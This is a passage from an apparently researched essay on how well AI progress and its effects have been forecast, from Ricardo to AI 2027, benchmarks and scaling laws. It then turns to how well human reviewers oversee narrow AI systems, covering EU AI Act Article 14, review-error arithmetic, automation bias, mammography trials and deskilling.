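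Ricardo was also right to change his mind about machines. In 1821, in the third edition of his main work, he added a chapter accepting the view of many workers that new machinery could harm them as a class. The incomes of hand-loom weavers collapsed over the following decades, and English wages in general lagged behind output until around the middle of the century. Ricardo had seen the danger, but he couldn't say how long it would last or what work the weavers' grandchildren would do instead.

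The mill owner Robert Owen made the most useful forecast. In 1815 he wrote that the spread of factories would form a new kind of character in the population, and do lasting harm unless Parliament stepped in. Parliament passed a weak law on child labour in 1819 and a stronger one, with inspectors, in 1833. People saw the harm coming and partly corrected it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but children who started in the mills in 1815 had grown up by the time the inspectors arrived.

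Malthus and Ricardo were further off about the institutions that grew up around industry. Both wanted to phase out England's poor relief, yet within a century of Ricardo's death the British state was paying old-age pensions. Condorcet again came closer. He proposed insurance funds to support the old, widows and orphans, an idea Malthus attacked in his essay.

### What can be foreseen, and on what conditions

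We can predict the direction of some changes fairly safely. Work that machines can do will become cheaper compared with work that still needs people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that needs people include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. So long as such work needs people, it will take up a growing share of what a rich society spends. We can predict some constraints just as safely. AI can't create more land, and chip factories will take years to build, at least until robots build them.

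Forecasters can also work out much of what follows if a stated condition holds. If $\sigma$ is one half and a tenth of the work is unchanged, output can't rise more than tenfold unless workers move into that tenth. If doubling AI's abilities more than doubles the speed of AI research, progress will accelerate as long as that remains true. These results are useful because people can watch the conditions even if they can't predict them. Ricardo's forecast about imported grain was also conditional.

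The date when a condition will be met is much harder to foresee. Economists can't yet measure $e$ well enough to say whether AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration. Inventions are even harder to foresee, for the reason Popper gave, and they may matter more than growth. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's main benefit could be several more decades of healthy life for people now living. A growth model can't predict that, or how it would change marriage, work and pensions.

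It is also very hard to say who will gain power. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the owners of machines receive all the income if machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, workers eventually receive all the income instead. A small difference in which tasks machines can eventually do therefore reverses the result. In the slow version, neither outcome is visible for generations.

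Which countries gain power depends on which of the three loops takes off first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an explosion in software alone to favour the United States and whoever owns the leading chips and algorithms there. If progress also needed better chip designs, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they help make chips. If it needed vast numbers of robots and factories, China and the Gulf states might do best. Someone could predict economic growth quite accurately and still be wrong about which government, company or class ended up in charge.

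## How well have AI's progress and effects been foreseen so far?

People have published dated forecasts about AI for more than sixty years, and many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can be checked. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are fairly easy to check, because someone can run a test on the forecast date. Forecasts of their effects on jobs or elections are harder to check and have a worse record so far.

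### Dates for human-level machines

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. When Vinge made his own forecast in 1993, he knew about such failures because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 hasn't passed yet. But the range covers 25 years, so the forecast is hard to get wrong and not much use for planning.

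Recent forecasts have moved in both directions. According to Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, users of Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and general AI in July 2033. About five months later, in late July 2026, Metaculus showed August 2028 and October 2032. The date for weakly general AI had moved six months later, so it was no closer than before, while the date for general AI had moved nine months earlier.

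Professional researchers' forecasts aren't much steadier. Wesney also cites a 2023 survey in which 1,714 researchers gave, on average, even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but an average that shifts by thirteen years between surveys a year apart can't have had a firm basis.

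### One year ahead

Over a single year, forecasters have done much better. The research organisation Epoch AI helped to analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
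| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |

OpenAI's o3 model had just raised some of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's from 2% to 24%, and not every forecaster used the new figure. Even so, two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right. Most of the forecasters expected dramatic things from AI, and half thought that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2030. Yet they overshot on only one benchmark, and those who expected such machines later were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. People's views on AGI seem to have little bearing on how well they can forecast next year's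 scores.

Faulty tests may partly explain why forecasts of SWE-bench scores were too high. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asking how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected.

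A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The expert forecast of 14% meant roughly two problems, so the experts were off by three. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a pattern. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In 2021, forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later, and it scored 50%.

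Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025 on 38 questions. The tournament was about long-term dangers, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

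Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the compiler marks as mostly false. One programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would produce AGI by the end of that year, and it didn't. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. None did. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found a computer-checkable proof of one of the problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof stands, an AI helped solve one less than a year after the commentator's deadline, though it wasn't OpenAI's.

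The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate alone can't show whether forecasters are good at predicting AI, because someone who forecast only near-certainties would score far better and tell readers much less.

### The marks for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence within 2027. It includes many numbers so that people can check its predictions. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

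They calculated such a figure by comparing how far each measure had moved with how far they had predicted it would move in the scenario. They had expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. The overall figure depends on how these results are combined. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the pace came to 75%, largely because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

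In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, putting progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The estimate rose partly because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench. Their biggest error was about public opinion, as the survey they used showed no rise in the importance people gave to AI. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

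The group's forecasts have changed much more than its grades for past predictions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. METR then examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

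Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own laboratories, where AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths forecast by extrapolating from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, and those forecast in the original *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

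Naam and METR could both be right. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite answer, while a researcher's real request may be vague or impossible (Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for this). A laboratory could also speed up considerably by delegating thousands of 16-minute tasks. Naam's figures are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon of many hours as the length of job that someone can safely delegate, but they don't measure how fast a company's next model improves, which is what METR was trying to estimate.

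A model of AI's future can also be nearly right in most of its parts and still give a bad date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would become affordable, from trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective in which she comes out close on spending and chip prices. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years,

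$$1.3^5 \approx 3.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3^5 = 243$$

so the error alone is a factor of about 65. She had said beforehand that this was the number she was least sure of.

### Smooth losses and sudden skills

One thing about language models has been remarkably easy to forecast. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that really come next. The loss follows scaling laws, which are simple formulas that link it to the size of the model and the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

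$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ is the amount of text, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Doubling $N$ shrinks the middle term by about 21%, and doubling $D$ shrinks the last term by about 18%. OpenAI used a formula like this to predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was accurate.

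But the skills that customers buy have been harder to foresee. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, Stanford and elsewhere collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero up to about 13 billion weights and then improved sharply.

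Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the examiner gives credit only if the whole answer is right. The score is then $p^{10}$, if errors in different steps are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answers fully right |
|---|---|
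| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has many steps and a model gets credit only when every step is right, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95% will seem to learn almost nothing at first and then improve suddenly. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, scores improved gradually instead of jumping.

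This helps forecasters, who can track accuracy per step and predict a jump. But the jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The reply also doesn't cover every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even with a smooth scoring rule. A year later Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from scaling trends, and found a close fit to a simple trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the set-up could also change the shape of the curve.

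In November 2026 OpenAI released the best evidence so far on how loss relates to skill in leading models. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed test set and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, the company's models became very strong at mathematics and at breaking into computers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

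Even the smooth decline in pretraining loss has become less predictable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the same data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, not to time. But a straight-line forecast from the first three years would have been badly wrong about the fourth. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, so they may be a poor guide to how well the models predict anything else.

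### From abilities to effects

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post forecasting how AI would develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got most of it right, though the blog's author is sympathetic to him, having helped him write *AI 2027*. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected. But one social effect he predicted, a rise in AI propaganda, never came.

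The 421 forecasters for 2025 were similarly uneven on effects. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests they did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

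Assessments of a revenue forecast can change within months, even though revenue is easy to count. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked down a well-known 2024 essay for expecting about $100 billion a year in revenue, because the highest estimate that spring was about $60 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

### Radiologists

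In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and machines match specialists at finding some diseases in some kinds of scan, so Hinton was partly right about ability, but he was wrong about jobs. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Vacancies were also at a record, although regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for use in the field. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images.

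Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists failed because he treated one task, reading images, as the whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. If a machine did all the reading instantly and perfectly, a radiologist could handle at most $1/0.64$, or about 1.6, times as many cases. Hospitals also order more scans when scans become cheaper and faster. Someone could have worked this out at the time without knowing anything about neural networks.

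### Young workers

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford made the best-known forecast about AI and jobs before chatbots. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the chance that a job could be automated at 79% for lorry drivers and 4% for application software developers. So far, AI has changed programming far more than lorry driving.

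Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford have used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, to study whose employment has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 they reported that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment among older developers had held steady or grown. In an update published in August 2026, they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread job losses among workers as a whole.

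Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally. It doesn't rule out that firms in trouble stop hiring beginners first, regardless of AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and found that chatbots had changed average pay and hours by no more than a couple of per cent. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can use AI to avoid hiring juniors without changing its existing staff's pay or hours.

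Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. His forecast runs until 2030. So far, American data suggest he was right about which workers would be hurt first, but they show nothing on the scale he described. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects less dramatic change. Beginners made up 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023 but only 7% in late 2025, and the median expert expects the share to be about 8% in 2040.

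### Elections

In January 2024, with national elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to swing votes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will change society slowly, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half weren't meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or using ordinary editing software. Meta said that AI material made up less than 1% of the election, political and social falsehoods that its fact-checkers rated. Second Thoughts notes that one *AI 2027* author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

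These counts include only what somebody noticed, and a campaign of private conversations with chatbots would leave few traces. Such a campaign might work, since chatbots shifted people's political opinions in experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. But the forecasters of 2024 mostly worried about convincing fake videos. They were right that these would become easy to make, but they overlooked that lies were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that propagandists usually have trouble finding people who will believe them, which better fakes don't solve.

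### Systems beyond the record

The most accurate forecasts had two advantages that may not last. The forecasters knew which test they were predicting, and the trend didn't change before the year was over. Forecasters are now running out of useful tests. Stanford HAI, a research institute that publishes an annual index of AI, warns that AI systems are reaching the maximum scores on benchmarks, that leading companies are disclosing less, and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Without good measurements, forecasters can't check their predictions or learn from their mistakes.

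The trend is most likely to change if AI speeds up AI research, because the older data come from a time when it hardly did. If Naam is right that real tasks lag 100-fold behind a forecast, closing the gap would take about 6.6 doublings of task length. That is a little over two years if the length doubles every four months, and more than six and a half years if it doubles once a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, therefore advises people to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving.

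Nobody has a method for predicting which abilities AI will gain next. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz says he thinks it will gain some that people weren't considering. He was writing as American security agencies and eight large technology companies were responding to advances in code-breaking whose details were still unclear.

Extrapolation to more capable systems is weakest for social effects, even though AI has so far affected radiologists and elections less than expected. Radiologists kept their jobs because machines could do only some of the work. An AGI, by definition, could do nearly all the cognitive part of the rest, so the limitation that protected those jobs for ten years would largely disappear. Hospitals might still keep their radiologists because patients prefer them or the law requires a doctor's signature, but that would be a new forecast about patients and legislators, and Hinton's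 mistake is no evidence for it.

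## How well do people oversee narrow AI systems?

Narrow AI systems already read scans, rank job applicants and flag suspicious benefit claims, usually with a person who can overrule them. Researchers have measured how much that person helps, so we can assess how well people oversee these systems without forecasting.

The first reason to have such a person is that narrow systems often fail on cases unlike their training data, as KataGo did with rings of stones, and a person may notice when this happens. In 2021, for example, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described how the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a program that warned doctors of sepsis, because the arrival of Covid-19 patients had caused many false alarms.

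Narrow systems also lack context. A program that scores loan applications can't consider that an applicant missed two payments because her bank froze the wrong account, unless somebody has included that in its inputs. Nobody can sue, sack or shame a program, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds another reason for oversight, from the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oversight can prevent harm when people misuse a system or use it for something its makers never intended.

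### Approvers, monitors and auditors

People use the word "oversight" for several jobs. An approver looks at each case and decides whether to accept the system's answer, like a caseworker who signs off on benefit decisions. A monitor lets the system act and steps in if something looks wrong, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. An auditor decides beforehand what a system may do, checks its results afterwards and can withdraw it.

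Approvers can stop a bad decision before it affects anyone, but they are slow. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, says they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Monitors can cover far more decisions, but people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, its safety driver had been looking at her phone, according to federal investigators.

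Auditors come too late to help the first people harmed, but they can see patterns that approvers and monitors can't. When researchers checked the sepsis program that Michigan switched off, they found that it had missed about two thirds of cases. They went through 38,455 hospital stays and also found that about 88% of its alarms were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning (Sánchez, 2026). Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the program before anyone independent tested it. Their doctors saw its alarms one patient at a time, so even careful doctors couldn't have worked out its failure rate.

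### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The best-known law on oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, its five paragraphs come to this:

- Paragraph 1: The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes giving it a suitable interface.
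- Paragraph 2: The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in misuse that one could reasonably foresee.
- Paragraph 3: The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them in where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or does both.
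- Paragraph 4: So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers (a) to understand what the system can and can't do and to watch for malfunctions, (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it, (c) to interpret the output correctly, (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and (e) to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.
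- Paragraph 5: If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the rule disproportionate.

Most of this describes approvers and monitors. The Act covers auditing mainly in other articles, such as those on monitoring products after sale. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

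None of this applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Those standards could still make "effective" measurable. The Commission's copy of the Act showed no further amendment on 24 October 2026, though Sánchez advises checking again, since the timetable has already changed once.

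### Does a person improve on the machine?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone and how well the two performed together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

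People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

That second average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better on average than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse on average than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the experiments in effect test people as approvers of the AI's output.

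One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, including two in which the program was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the program's answer, which was still worse than the program alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the program. Showing people the program's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

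The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better than the rest, though this is only a correlation. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

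These experiments measure average performance on tasks where mistakes are common, so they provide little evidence about whether a person overseeing a system would prevent a rare disaster. Many people want human oversight for that reason.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions and gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong. A reviewer catches a fraction $c$ of the errors, but also overrides a fraction $f$ of the correct decisions. The number of errors left is

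$$N\left[e(1-c) + (1-e)f\right]$$

Take 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions. She misses 40 errors. She also spoils 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions, so 238 are now wrong, more than twice as many as before she started. If all errors cost the same, her work reduces the total only when $ec > (1-e)f$, which means

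$$e > \frac{f}{c+f} = \frac{0.02}{0.62} \approx 3.2\%$$

| Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Review helps if the system's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 9.1% |

For this reviewer, learning to leave correct decisions alone would help more than learning to catch nearly every error, because she sees far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

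The two programs that were 73% accurate fit the same formula. Each got 27% of its answers wrong. The people who looked at birds raised accuracy to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. The people who looked at hotel reviews lowered accuracy by four points, so they must have overridden at least 5% of the program's correct answers, and more if they also corrected any errors.

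Errors are rarely all equally harmful, though. In the example with 10,000 decisions, review prevents 60 errors and causes 198, so it is worth doing if an error it prevents would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as one it causes. A bank reviewing small loans might not meet that condition. A court deciding whether a face in a video belongs to the accused almost certainly would, since jailing the wrong person is far worse than having to look for other evidence. This is a good argument for the rule in Article 14 that two people must confirm a match. If each of them misses 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%.

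Reviewing fewer decisions can also help. Suppose the system can pick out its 1,000 least certain decisions, and 70 of the 100 errors are among them. A reviewer who looks only at these catches 42 errors and wrongly changes about 19 correct decisions. That leaves about 77 errors, fewer than with no review, with a tenth of the work of a full review. This assumes that she is as accurate on these decisions as on the others, which is optimistic, because cases that are hard for the system may be hard for her too.

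### Automation bias

Seeing a machine's answer can change a reviewer's own, so the share of errors she catches isn't fixed. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

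These gaps somewhat overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. A smaller 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues included the no-advice comparison, with ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examining 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and only 39% with them. The AI gave no wrong advice about these cancers but failed to mark them, and readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

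Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In another trial from 2026, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's unaltered suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately, although they were free to ignore the model. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. But it is a reason to doubt that Article 14 achieves much by requiring that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. The same doubt applies to the Act's separate duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which the amendment kept in force with small changes.

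People show the same bias toward human advice. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

In all three recent experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be from a product in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. People might be more careful when the stakes are real, but they also have much less reason to stay alert when a system is right 99 times in 100. It therefore isn't clear whether the experiments overstate or understate the problem.

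Automation bias lowers $c$, but it also lowers $f$, because someone who accepts everything never changes a correct decision to a wrong one. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves 100 errors, while the conscientious reviewer in the example leaves 238. The first reviewer still does harm if others rely on her signature as proof of a check.

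### Breast screening in Sweden

The most encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score and helped the radiologists interpret the images. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score.

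Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is better, because the extra ones might be harmless while dangerous ones are missed. So Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

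In MASAI, radiologists focused on the scans where errors were most likely, much as in the example with 1,000 uncertain decisions, but a person still looked at every scan. No group had its scans read by software alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the software. It also tested only one product in one country, and nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives.

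Another arrangement avoids automation bias by hiding the software's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had found anything. The researchers found this better than conventional double reading. It protects the radiologists' independence but doesn't reduce the amount they have to read, and that reduction was a large part of MASAI's appeal.

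### Loss of skill

An overseer who relies on a system every day may lose the skill she needs to correct it. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software helps by marking possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 55% of examinations with the software and 40% without it.

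In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported that, after such software arrived at four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas less often in colonoscopies done without AI. They found at least one in 28.4% of 795 such colonoscopies in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The same group of 19 experienced doctors did all the examinations. According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

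The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

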